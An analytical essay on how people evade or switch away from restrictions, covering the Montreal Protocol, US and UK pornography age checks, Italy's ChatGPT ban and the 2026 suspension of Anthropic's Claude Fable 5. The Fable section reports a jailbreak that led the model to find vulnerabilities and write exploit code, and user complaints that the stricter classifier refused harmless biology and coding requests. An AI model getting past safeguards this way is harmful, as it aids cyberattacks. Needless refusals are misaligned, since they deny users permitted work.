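According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 UN assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept their current policies. The UN is publishing its next assessment in stages, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) states that the full report is due at the end of 2026. Antarctic recovery may come later than the 2022 estimate, as The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers now expect it by the 2070s.

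The feedstock study projects that ozone at middle latitudes will recover in about 2073. Without the seven-year delay, the date would be 2066, still far later than the UN's estimate of 2040 for the world outside the polar regions. The study must be using a different measure of recovery, so its estimate of the delay is more useful than its recovery date.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress. In 2025 the hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, with an average area of 18.7 million square kilometers, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). In 2026 it averaged about 25 million square kilometers and was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals could not have changed nearly enough in a year to explain the difference. NOAA attributes the larger hole to an unusually strong polar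 vortex, a ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica.

A better test is how large the hole would have been with more chlorine in the air. NASA's Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had stayed at the peak they reached around 2000. Since then, their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the hole appeared.

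Even this comparison understates what the treaty achieved, because without it CFC levels would probably have kept rising after 2000. The UN Environment Programme estimates that, by 2030, the treaty will prevent around 2 million cases of skin cancer a year compared with a world without it. That figure, from a 2024 speech in EIN Presswire's *Protecting the ozone layer for people, nature and climate stability*, depends on assumptions about how much CFC use would have grown and how people would have behaved in stronger sunlight, but there is little doubt that the treaty reduces skin cancer.

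### Was this an unusually easy case?

Skeptics can object that CFCs were easy to replace. Fairly few chemical companies made them, and those companies could earn money from the substitutes. Users, such as refrigerator owners, did not care which gas they used as long as it kept their food cold or otherwise did its job.

This explanation is largely right, but having few producers is not enough to prevent a shift to something worse. OxyContin had only one producer, and some of its users still moved to heroin. Having a substitute readily available is not enough either, since heroin and Germany's coal plants were readily available and made the outcome worse.

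CFCs were different because the convenient substitutes were less harmful and came from companies that governments could also regulate. The Montreal Protocol is a weaker precedent where governments cannot regulate the suppliers of the substitute. International limits on AI would face this problem with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

The objection also overstates how ready the substitutes were. HCFCs still damaged ozone and HFCs warmed the climate, so each was acceptable only as a step toward something better. A firm deadline gave companies a reason to develop the next chemical, and the fund paid for poorer countries to adopt it. The treaty therefore made CFCs easier to replace.

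Detection may be the hardest part of the phase-out to copy, because few restricted activities leave a trace that a distant laboratory can measure. Even for these gases, monitoring has regional gaps, which campaign groups at the November 2026 meeting were still asking governments to close.

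## Blocked websites: age checks on pornography and Italy's ChatGPT ban

The Montreal Protocol worked partly because governments could regulate the companies that made the substitutes. When a government restricts a website, the substitute may be one click away, and its owner may be in a country where the regulator has little power.

People who lose access to a website can also evade the block, usually with a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN sends a person's internet traffic through a server somewhere else, so the person appears to websites to be in the server's location. Evading a block and switching to another service both weaken the restriction, but they have different effects on harm, because a person who switches may end up with a better or worse service instead of the same one.

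### Age-check laws in the United States

On January 1, 2023, Louisiana became the first US state to require pornography sites to check that visitors were at least 18. Its law applies to sites where more than a third of the material is pornographic. These sites must check ages using government ID or a commercial verification service, and face fines of up to $5,000 a day for failing to do so. The Supreme Court upheld a similar Texas law by six votes to three in June 2025. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

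The largest sites responded differently. Pornhub, whose parent company Aylo is based in Canada, added an age check in Louisiana but blocked everyone, including adults, in nearly every other state with such a law. XVideos and XNXX, which belong to a Czech company, kept operating without checks. States had trouble enforcing their laws against a foreign company, and the two sites faced little legal pressure before 2025.

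### What people searched for

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data from January 2022 to October 2024 to study responses to age-verification laws. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51 percent lower than expected without the law, while searches for XVideos were 48.1 percent higher and searches for VPNs 23.6 percent higher. Searches for "porn" rose by 4.3 percent. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same three main figures. Another version of the preprint reports a 46.6 percent fall for Pornhub and a 34.2 percent rise for VPNs, so the direction of these changes is more certain than their size.

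The researchers used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the laws. This method combines data from unaffected places into an artificial place that closely matched the affected one before the event, whereas difference-in-differences usually compares the affected place with unaffected places as they are.

Suppose that searches in Louisiana closely followed a mix of 60 percent State A and 40 percent State B before Louisiana's law. After the law, a search index stands at 90 in State A and 80 in State B, so the mix gives 86. If Louisiana's index is 43, the estimated effect of the law is a 50 percent fall. Because states adopted their laws at different times, Lang and colleagues used a more general version, which estimates the trends that the unaffected states shared and how strongly each affected state had followed them.

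They also registered their hypotheses and main method in advance, so they couldn't later choose whichever method gave the most striking result. They had already looked at Louisiana by then, so the states that followed are the better test. The researchers then repeated the analysis with other reasonable choices of dates, comparison states and statistical model, and the resulting 3,200 estimates remained consistent with their hypotheses.

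Searches are an imperfect measure of visits, however, because people can also type in a site's address or use a bookmark. Google also scales each search term to its own busiest week, so a point on the Pornhub index represents a different number of searches than a point on the XVideos index. It would be wrong to subtract 48 from 51 and conclude that only 3 percent of users stopped.

VPNs also make the search data less reliable. Google locates a search by the computer's internet address, so if someone in Texas turns on a VPN and searches for Pornhub, Google may record the search in another state or country. The 51 percent fall therefore probably includes some people who kept using the site. Lang and colleagues found that searches for both sites closely tracked estimated visits, but this does not show how many people moved from one site to the other.

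### Where the viewing time went

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, came closer to measuring actual use. They had browsing records from 2022 to 2024 for a changing panel of about 550,000 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. Because the software was on panelists' own devices and the company running the panel recorded where they lived, a VPN did not hide their visits or their state. For each state where Pornhub shut off access, the economists compared the change in viewing time with the change in states where the site was still available.

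Four to eight weeks after a closure, time spent on Pornhub had fallen by 54 percent. The economists attribute most of the remaining 46 percent to VPNs, although their data do not show directly who was using one. Some of the remaining time may have been spent on the page announcing the block, but such visits should have become rarer as people learned of the closure, and the data did not show that decline.

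They then classified the 25 most-used adult sites by whether each had complied with the laws, and estimated what happened to the time people had spent on them.

| What happened to the viewing time | Share of all time on the top 25 sites | Share of time on complying sites |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never complied | About 50% | – |
| Stayed on complying sites, probably through VPNs | About 30% | 59% |
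| Moved from complying to non-complying sites | About 10% | 21% |
| Ended | About 10% | 21% |

About half of the viewing time was already on sites that ignored the laws, so the laws had no direct effect on it. On the sites that complied, evasion was nearly three times as common as moving elsewhere.

The laws still reduced time on all adult sites by about 8 percent, and on the top 25 by about 10 percent. But the panel was not representative of the people who visit these sites. About 87 percent of its devices were desktop computers, while Pornhub gets roughly 92 percent of its US visits from phones. The software also missed private browsing, but this is less likely to have biased the estimated change, because private browsing does not get around a block.

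The biggest gap is that the panel included no minors, the people the laws were meant to protect. Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence about them and found mixed results. Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, and teenagers might behave like the younger group. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in households without, perhaps because children had been using the family computer.

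### Why evasion and moving have different hazard ratios

A person who reaches Pornhub through a VPN sees the same videos, under the same moderation, as before the block, so the hazard ratio for evasion is close to 1. If it were exactly 1, evasion alone could not make the restriction backfire.

Lang and colleagues cite research showing that some VPN services alter or redirect their users' traffic, and that users often misunderstand how much privacy they are getting. A person who uses a VPN to evade an age check may therefore take on a new privacy risk.

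Moving to another site could have a much higher hazard ratio, because that site may have different content and weaker safety practices. In the browsing study, about half of the time that complying sites actually lost went to non-complying sites, and the other half was no longer spent on either. The displacement share is therefore about 0.5, and the break-even hazard ratio is about 2. This calculation excludes people who evaded the block, since their use never stopped.

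Counting evasion as a substitute with a hazard ratio of 1 gives the same break-even ratio of 2 for the time that moved. Evasion then restores 59 percent of the original harm, and the time that moved restores the other 41 percent if it is twice as harmful as before. If VPNs made evasion 10 percent more harmful than ordinary use, the break-even ratio would fall to about 1.7.

None of these studies measured whether people who moved came to more harm. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group that opposes the laws, argues that they push people toward sites that "often pose greater safety risks", but its evidence, a surge in searches and VPN use, does not show this. Outside the Beltway's *The War Against Porn* quotes a more specific argument, that visitors go to sites with worse moderation and no identity checks on uploaders. Pornhub began to tighten its own moderation and identity checks in late 2020,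 after allegations that it hosted abusive imagery.

The same article quotes a spokesperson for Aylo, which has a commercial interest in the debate, saying that visitor numbers in Louisiana immediately fell by 80 percent. That is much more than the 54 percent fall in viewing time across the browsing panel. Part of the difference may come from VPN users, whom Aylo would no longer count as visitors from Louisiana.

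Brown and colleagues provide some evidence against the more alarming versions of this claim. They found that almost all the time that shifted to other sites went to XVideos and XNXX, which were already among the most popular sites in the country, with no meaningful shift to sites outside the top 25. This rules out a large move by these adults to obscure sites, but it does not establish that those two sites were as safe as Pornhub.

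The hazard ratio also depends on which harm the law is meant to prevent. If the harm is that a child sees pornography at all, one large video site without age checks is probably about as harmful as another, and the ratio is close to 1. If the harm is exposure to videos of abuse or to malicious software, the ratio could be well above 2. For adults, it is unclear what harm to count, since research on the effects of pornography is mixed and some who stopped watching simply lost access to something legal.

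### Britain's age checks

Britain has applied its rules to the whole country and enforced them against sites based abroad. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, sites that allow pornography must check users' ages with a "highly effective" method, such as estimating age from an image of their face or matching a photo to an ID. Asking users to confirm that they are over 18 is not enough. The requirement took effect in January 2025 for sites that publish their own pornography and on July 25 for those that host other people's.

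Ofcom, the communications regulator, assessed the first results in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). By June 2026, all of the ten most popular pornography sites and 64 of the top 100 had introduced age checks, up from 41 of the top 100 in August 2025. Another ten had blocked British users. Ofcom had opened investigations into 88 sites, 73 percent of which then added checks or blocked British users. It had fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million.

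Traffic to sites that introduced age checks fell sharply, and some of it went to sites without checks. Of 17 sites without checks that Ofcom followed, ten gained visitors, including one that grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000. But total traffic to the 17 sites was broadly stable, so most of the lost traffic did not go to them. The other users may have moved to some of the thousands of smaller sites that Ofcom did not follow, stopped visiting, or used VPNs, which the traffic estimates can miss.

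The number of daily VPN users in the UK rose from about 650,000 before July 25 to 1.5 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 in November, according to Ofcom figures that Jain reports in *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage and Drop in Porn Traffic*. Those who stopped using VPNs may have given up, completed an age check or found a site without one. In the US, the Phoenix Center, a think tank critical of the state laws, found that searches for VPNs stayed high for about 20 weeks, while the increase in searches for "free porn" showed no sign of fading, which points to a lasting change in where people look.

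Unlike the American studies, Ofcom's research included children, tracking the devices of 8- to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026. In a four-week period, 8 percent of the children visited at least one pornography site. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks, and the other half, 4 percent of the panel, reached sites where pornography was freely available. About 87 percent of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met an age check and left.

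Five children visited pornography sites both before and after the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy used only Pornhub before the checks and visited 25 sites afterward. Five children are far too few to estimate a displacement share, but their records show the effects that both the law's supporters and its critics predicted.

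The averages also leave out the heaviest user. In Ofcom's *Children's passive online measurement pornography services report*, one child accounted for more than half the time the children spent on these sites, and Ofcom analyzed that child separately. Excluding that child gives a better picture of typical children but may leave out much of the harm.

Children seem less likely than American adults to use VPNs. Only 5 percent told Ofcom that they had used one in the previous six months to reach content or features meant for older people, though some may not have admitted it. Moving to a site without age checks was easier. When Ofcom searched Google for general pornography terms in May 2026, a third of the first-page results led to sites with no age check or block. For children, the hazard ratio of those sites therefore probably matters more than that of evasion.

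The number of top-100 sites with checks had been falling since January 2026, as sites without them became more popular. Ofcom concluded that the checks worked on individual sites but not yet across the sector. Ofcom enforces these rules itself, so its positive findings deserve some caution, but this conclusion is partly critical. Checks on phones and computers themselves could make VPNs less useful, but Brown and colleagues point out that such checks would not stop people from moving to sites that ignore the rules. Reducing that movement would require action against those sites or the search engines that lead to them.

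### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

People in Italy lost access to ChatGPT three years before users lost access to Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. On March 30, 2023, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT became unavailable there on April 1 and returned in late April.

The Garante gave four main reasons for the ban, which AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) quotes. OpenAI had not told people how it collected their data, and it had no legal basis for gathering so much of it to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and it had no age check, although OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13. La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali* (2023) reports that ten days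 before the order, a data leak exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information.

Many Italians seem to have looked for a way around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italy with a synthetic control made from other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected, on a scale where 100 is the peak for the period. The increase averaged about 21 points over the working week.

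They also looked at Tor, a free network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several computers. The number of Italians using its unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites and censors to recognize, rose by about 9 percent, while the number using its ordinary entry points barely changed. Like the American search data, these figures show increased interest in evasion, but not how many people succeeded.

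Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN used the same hosted model, with the same safeguards and faults. OpenAI still collected their data, so the hazard ratio for the harms that worried the Garante was again close to 1. Switching to another chatbot could have raised or lowered the ratio, depending on how that chatbot's company handled data and how accurate its answers were. Nobody measured how many people switched or whether they came to more harm.

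### The effect on Italian programmers

Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly studied the ban's effect on productivity. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to follow more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Using difference-in-differences, they found that Italian users who listed an employer or other organization were about 50 percent less likely to release a finished version of a program on the first two working days of the ban. The effect then disappeared. They suggest that people spent those two days finding ways around the ban.

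That result is weaker than it sounds. Releases are rare, so the chance of one on a given day fell only from 2.4 percent to about 1.2 percent. The economists tested four measures of activity for users with an affiliation and the same four for those without, and only this one of the eight results was statistically significant. They considered releases the best measure of output, but total activity did not fall.

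*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the earlier paper and came to a different conclusion. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and separated programmers by experience. After the ban began, experienced programmers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs, but their overall output did not change systematically. Less experienced programmers produced more and better work. They were about 10 percent more likely to record some output on each of the first two working days, and the effect then shrank.

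The economists think that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. They cite a study in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. Coding models have improved greatly since then, so a similar ban today might well reduce beginners' output.

Both papers cover only the first days of a ban that lasted about four weeks, partly because Easter interrupted normal work. They also don't isolate the effect of going without AI, because programmers could evade the ban with a VPN, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, remained available. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Claude and Google's Bard as other alternatives, although Bard was then open only to users in the United States and Britain. If many programmers used a VPN or switched to Copilot, the effect of losing AI help could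 have been larger than either paper found.

### What the Garante got from the ban

The Garante used the ban mainly as leverage. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, according to Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023). On April 11 the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to ask users their age when they registered and let people object to the use of their data for training. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* also required OpenAI to run a publicity campaign in the Italian media by May 15, submit a plan for proper age verification by May 31, and put that plan into effect by September 30.

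A calculation based only on where users went in April 2023 would therefore leave out most of what the Garante was trying to achieve. Two of its complaints, about training data and false statements, also concerned people who had never used ChatGPT. Keeping Italians off the service for a few weeks did little for these people, who stood to benefit only if OpenAI changed its practices. Any such improvement would last long after the ban, while the disruption that Kreitmeir and Raschky measured faded within days.

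The American laws gave Pornhub no comparable reason to change and return. It could restore access by adding age checks, but its largest competitors were operating without them, and its experience in Louisiana suggested that most visitors would leave rather than prove their age.

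## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, worldwide for 19 days. Italy's order had removed ChatGPT from only one country. By June 2026 users had many other models to choose from, including weaker hosted models from Anthropic and open-weight models from China. Records of programmers' work and of traffic to competing models give some idea of where Fable 5's users went.

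### An order addressed to one company

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, alongside Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks, and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in software.

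At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone that day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* assured customers that its other models would stay available. The strongest of these was Opus 4.8, which was two weeks old.

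The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs an export license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls on AI models and on access to them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

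The government did not publish the letter at the time or explain its legal basis. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the most likely authority was a 2018 export control law. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

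Lutnick wrote in his letter that there was an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries deploying or obtaining the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details, but understood that the government was reacting to a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

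Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It argued that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It later tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, an older and less capable Claude model. Anthropic warned that no company could release a new model if the government recalled models for flaws like this one.

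Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the results. If the results are right, the suspension did almost nothing to prevent the kind of misuse described in the Amazon report, because anyone could get the same help from a model that was still online. The hazard ratio for that misuse was about 1 whichever model people moved to.

But the government may have been worried about more than one jailbreak. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards block those abilities in Fable 5. No one had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of them, but Anthropic expects someone eventually will. The disagreement was therefore largely about the chance of a rare and serious failure, and tests on a few minor vulnerabilities cannot settle it.

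It is also unclear how much the suspension affected the users Lutnick had in mind. Gordon (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Anthropic did not offer its models in China. Anyone using Fable 5 there was already evading a restriction, perhaps with a VPN or someone else's account, and could probably have evaded a nationality check as well. Shutting the model off for everyone was more effective against these users than the order's own terms would have been, but it also cut off a very large number of ordinary customers. There are no public data on what foreign intelligence services did next. The available studies cover programmers and paying customers, who may have behaved differently.

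### The return with a stricter filter

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

Claude Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were very strong.

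The stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably innocent requests, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would usually reach only something harmless. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead, so the substitute is a model that Anthropic chose and can monitor. A frustrated user can still take the request to another company.

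Some users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions and was more restrictive about coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Subscribers could also use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and only until July 7, after which they would have to pay for it separately. Anthropic later extended subscribers' access through July 12. These changes make it hard to tell why some people did not go back to the model.

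### What programmers used instead

Hua (2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, a November preprint based on public GitHub projects. Programmers on GitHub propose code changes in pull requests, and a change becomes part of the project when someone merges it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can add a line naming the model that helped write the code.

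Hua identified 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5.

| Period | Labeled pull requests that named Fable 5 | Share of all the Fable users' pull requests that had a Claude label |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 available, June 9–12 | 82.3% | 16.5% |
| Suspension, June 15–30 | 0.9% | 6.7% |
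| Fable 5 back, July 2–15 | 26.9% | 8.1% |

During the suspension, 74.6 percent of the pull requests that Hua could trace to a model were labeled Opus 4.8, a weaker model from the same company as Fable 5, with its own safeguards.

However, the labels name only Claude models, so the 74.6 percent does not measure the share of Fable 5 work that moved to Opus 4.8. Suppose developers had made 100 pull requests with Fable 5, then moved 50 of them to a Chinese model, 37 to Opus 4.8 and 13 to other Claude models. Opus 4.8 would account for 74 percent of the labeled pull requests, the same percentage as if all 100 had stayed with Claude models and 74 had moved to Opus 4.8.

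Labels were also scarce. Only 84 of the 253 Fable users who opened pull requests during the suspension opened any with a Claude label. Multiplying the table's two columns gives a rough estimate of the share of all these developers' pull requests that named each model. Fable 5's share fell from almost 14 percent to nearly zero, while Opus 4.8's rose from at most 3 percent to about 5 percent. Labeled Opus use therefore replaced between a sixth and a little over a third of the labeled Fable use. The rest could have gone to Claude without a label, to another company's model or to no model at all.

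The fall in Claude labels was most likely a return to the earlier level after a brief rise. Claude labels appeared on 6.7 percent of these developers' pull requests both before Fable 5 came out and during the suspension. In the three days after the launch, the developers were probably trying out the new model and naming it more often than usual. Some may still have switched to other companies' models, but the fall in labels is not evidence that they did.

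### Little sign of lost work

Hua mainly asked whether the stronger model helped people get more done. Fable 5 had scored 80.0 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability, against 69.2 percent for Opus 4.8. Hua used difference-in-differences to compare the share of pull requests merged within seven days between the Fable users and the other developers. The analysis adjusted for lasting differences between developers and for changes that affected everyone on the same day.

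The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension, with a 95 percent range from −1.4 to +4.3. Developers did not use the model for everything even when it was available, and adjusting for this gives an estimated gain of 2.7 points for pull requests that used it, with a range from −2.6 to +8.0. Developers opened about as many pull requests as before, averaging 4.8 a day before the launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterward.

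When Hua included all the developers' pull requests, with or without a label, and weighted each developer equally, the gain was 3.6 points and just statistically significant. A typical developer may have benefited a little more than the main estimate implies. But five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next showed no improvement, with the merge rate changing by −0.9 points (range −1.9 to +0.2).

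Merging is a weak measure of quality, though. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95 percent of the merged work themselves, and 90 percent of it had no approval from any other account. More than nine in ten pull requests were already being merged before the launch, so the merge rate had little room to rise. A merge shows that a developer was satisfied with the code, but not how long it took to write or how well it worked.

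Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI models tasks that older models can already handle. If so, most of them had little reason to look beyond Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 was suspended. People who wanted help that only the strongest model could give would have had more reason to look elsewhere, and they may include the people the government was most worried about. A small average loss therefore suggests a low displacement share among ordinary programmers but is weak evidence about determined attackers.

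The slow return to Fable 5 is also weaker evidence than it looks. A third of the labeled pull requests in July had a Claude label that named no model, and most of those came from one developer who had customized the label. Excluding that developer's pull requests with no model named raises Fable 5's share from 26.9 to about 37 percent. Anthropic had also released another model, Sonnet 5, on June 30, and subscribers faced the limit on Fable use. Many developers may have gone back to Fable 5 only for their hardest tasks.

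### The claim that users went to China

While Fable 5 was offline, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Gordon wrote that the order could give Chinese open-weight models a big boost, and the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* made a similar case.

The main figures behind this claim come from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to hundreds of models through one account. *Quantitative Analysis*, an independent blog post, calculated each developer's share of weekly traffic from OpenRouter's data. The post counts only prompt tokens, the fragments of text that users and their software send to a model. The table's volume changes for every company except Anthropic are calculated from the post's shares and its rounded weekly totals of 29 trillion and 32 trillion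 tokens.

| Developer | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 23–29 | Change in weekly volume between the last two periods (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −0.3 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | 0.0 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.7 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −0.9 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 |
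| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −0.2 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +0.6 |

The zeros for Z.ai are wrong. The same post includes a daily series in which an older model, GLM-5.1, received about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. That is more than 0.4 trillion a week, or almost 2 percent of all traffic. The later shares closely match the daily figures for GLM-5.2 alone, so the table apparently leaves out the older model. With both models included, Z.ai's traffic rose from about 0.4 trillion tokens a week to 2.3 trillion, which is still a very large increase.

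OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) would be a better source, but its leaderboard covers at most the latest thirty days, so the edition with data to September 9 no longer includes June. One contemporary report, in the trade publication The Stack, is consistent with the blog post. It said GLM ranked seventh on OpenRouter in late June, which is also its rank in the table.

### How much of GLM's traffic came from Anthropic?

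Anthropic's weekly traffic fell from 5.95 trillion to 5.63 trillion tokens, while GLM-5.2, a new model, reached about 2.1 trillion. If all 0.32 trillion tokens that Anthropic lost had gone to GLM-5.2, they would account for only 15 percent of its traffic.

That comparison understates Anthropic's loss, because total traffic was growing. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7 percent share, it would have received about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, or 1 trillion more than it did. Even if all of that extra 1 trillion went to GLM-5.2, more than half of the new model's traffic came from somewhere else.

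Anthropic's share might not have stayed at 20.7 percent without the suspension, since that figure comes from the week of Fable 5's launch, when many people were trying the model. If the share had returned to its earlier 19.1 percent, the shortfall would be only about 0.5 trillion. But Fable 5 might also have kept gaining customers. The suspension could explain all of GLM-5.2's traffic only if Anthropic's share would otherwise have reached about 24 percent.

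Some of the shortfall probably went to other companies too. OpenAI gained about 0.6 trillion tokens a week and Xiaomi about 0.7 trillion. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost about 0.9 trillion, nearly three times Anthropic's loss, although no government had restricted its models. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Anthropic was the only major company to miss out on the growth, but its own table shows that MiniMax, Tencent and Google also lost traffic.

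MiniMax's best model, MiniMax-M3, was also open-weight, but GLM-5.2 was clearly stronger. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index that combines nine tests, and MiniMax-M3 scored 44, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Much of GLM-5.2's traffic may therefore have come from people who already used open-weight models, not from people leaving a safeguarded hosted model.

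These figures cover only traffic within OpenRouter, which cautions that they do not represent the whole market or the use of a developer's own service. Someone who had used Fable 5 through an Anthropic subscription and then tried GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter would add to GLM's traffic without reducing Anthropic's traffic there. The calculation therefore cannot put an upper limit on how many Fable users moved to GLM-5.2. The share who moved to another company was probably lower among Anthropic's subscribers than among OpenRouter's customers, who have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch.

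Token counts can also exaggerate a switch. According to the blog post, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens for a typical test task, while GPT-5.5 used 16,000. A customer who moved the same work from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 could therefore appear to be doing much more of it. Opus 4.8 used 41,000, so a move from that model would barely change the count.

### A new model at a low price

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 so soon after the suspension that weekly figures cannot separate the effects of the two events. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* reports that Z.ai first made the model available on June 13, the day after the order, and published the weights on June 16.

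After Fable 5 went offline on a Friday evening, daily traffic to Z.ai's GLM-5.1 fell to 42 billion tokens on Saturday and 36 billion on Sunday. It reached only 50 billion on Monday, still below its usual 63 billion. GLM-5.1 was already on OpenRouter, so its traffic should have risen over those three days if Fable 5's absence alone had sent people to Z.ai. Traffic jumped to 231 billion tokens on Tuesday, June 16, when Z.ai formally announced GLM-5.2. It reached 345 billion the next day, then collapsed as the new model replaced GLM-5.1.

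Three days is a short time, and two of them fell on a weekend. GLM-5.1 may have been too weak to attract anyone used to Fable 5. Still, the timing fits the release of a better model much more closely than it fits the suspension.

The new model could have attracted customers even without Washington's actions. It cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5 and scored 51 on the combined index, not far behind Opus 4.8's 56. The programmer Simon Willison noted that it came second only to Fable 5 in a ranking of models for building websites. He also found that nine providers offered it on OpenRouter, so customers could try it without running it themselves.

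The combined OpenRouter share of three American companies, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, fell from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in June, the newspaper Dawn reported. In *Quantitative Analysis*, their share was already 33 percent in the week of June 2–8, before Anthropic launched Fable 5, so the suspension cannot have caused the long decline. Over the next three weeks, their share fell to about 29 percent, roughly in line with the earlier decline of about one percentage point a week.

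The suspension may nevertheless have helped Z.ai by giving it publicity. The company promoted GLM-5.2 as an alternative to models that "can suddenly become unavailable", and its shares rose by more than 30 percent on the Monday after the order. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, by the policy researchers Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), called the release of GLM-5.2 and two other models a response to the order. Z.ai could have adjusted its launch date and advertising within a day, but it could not have developed the model in that time.

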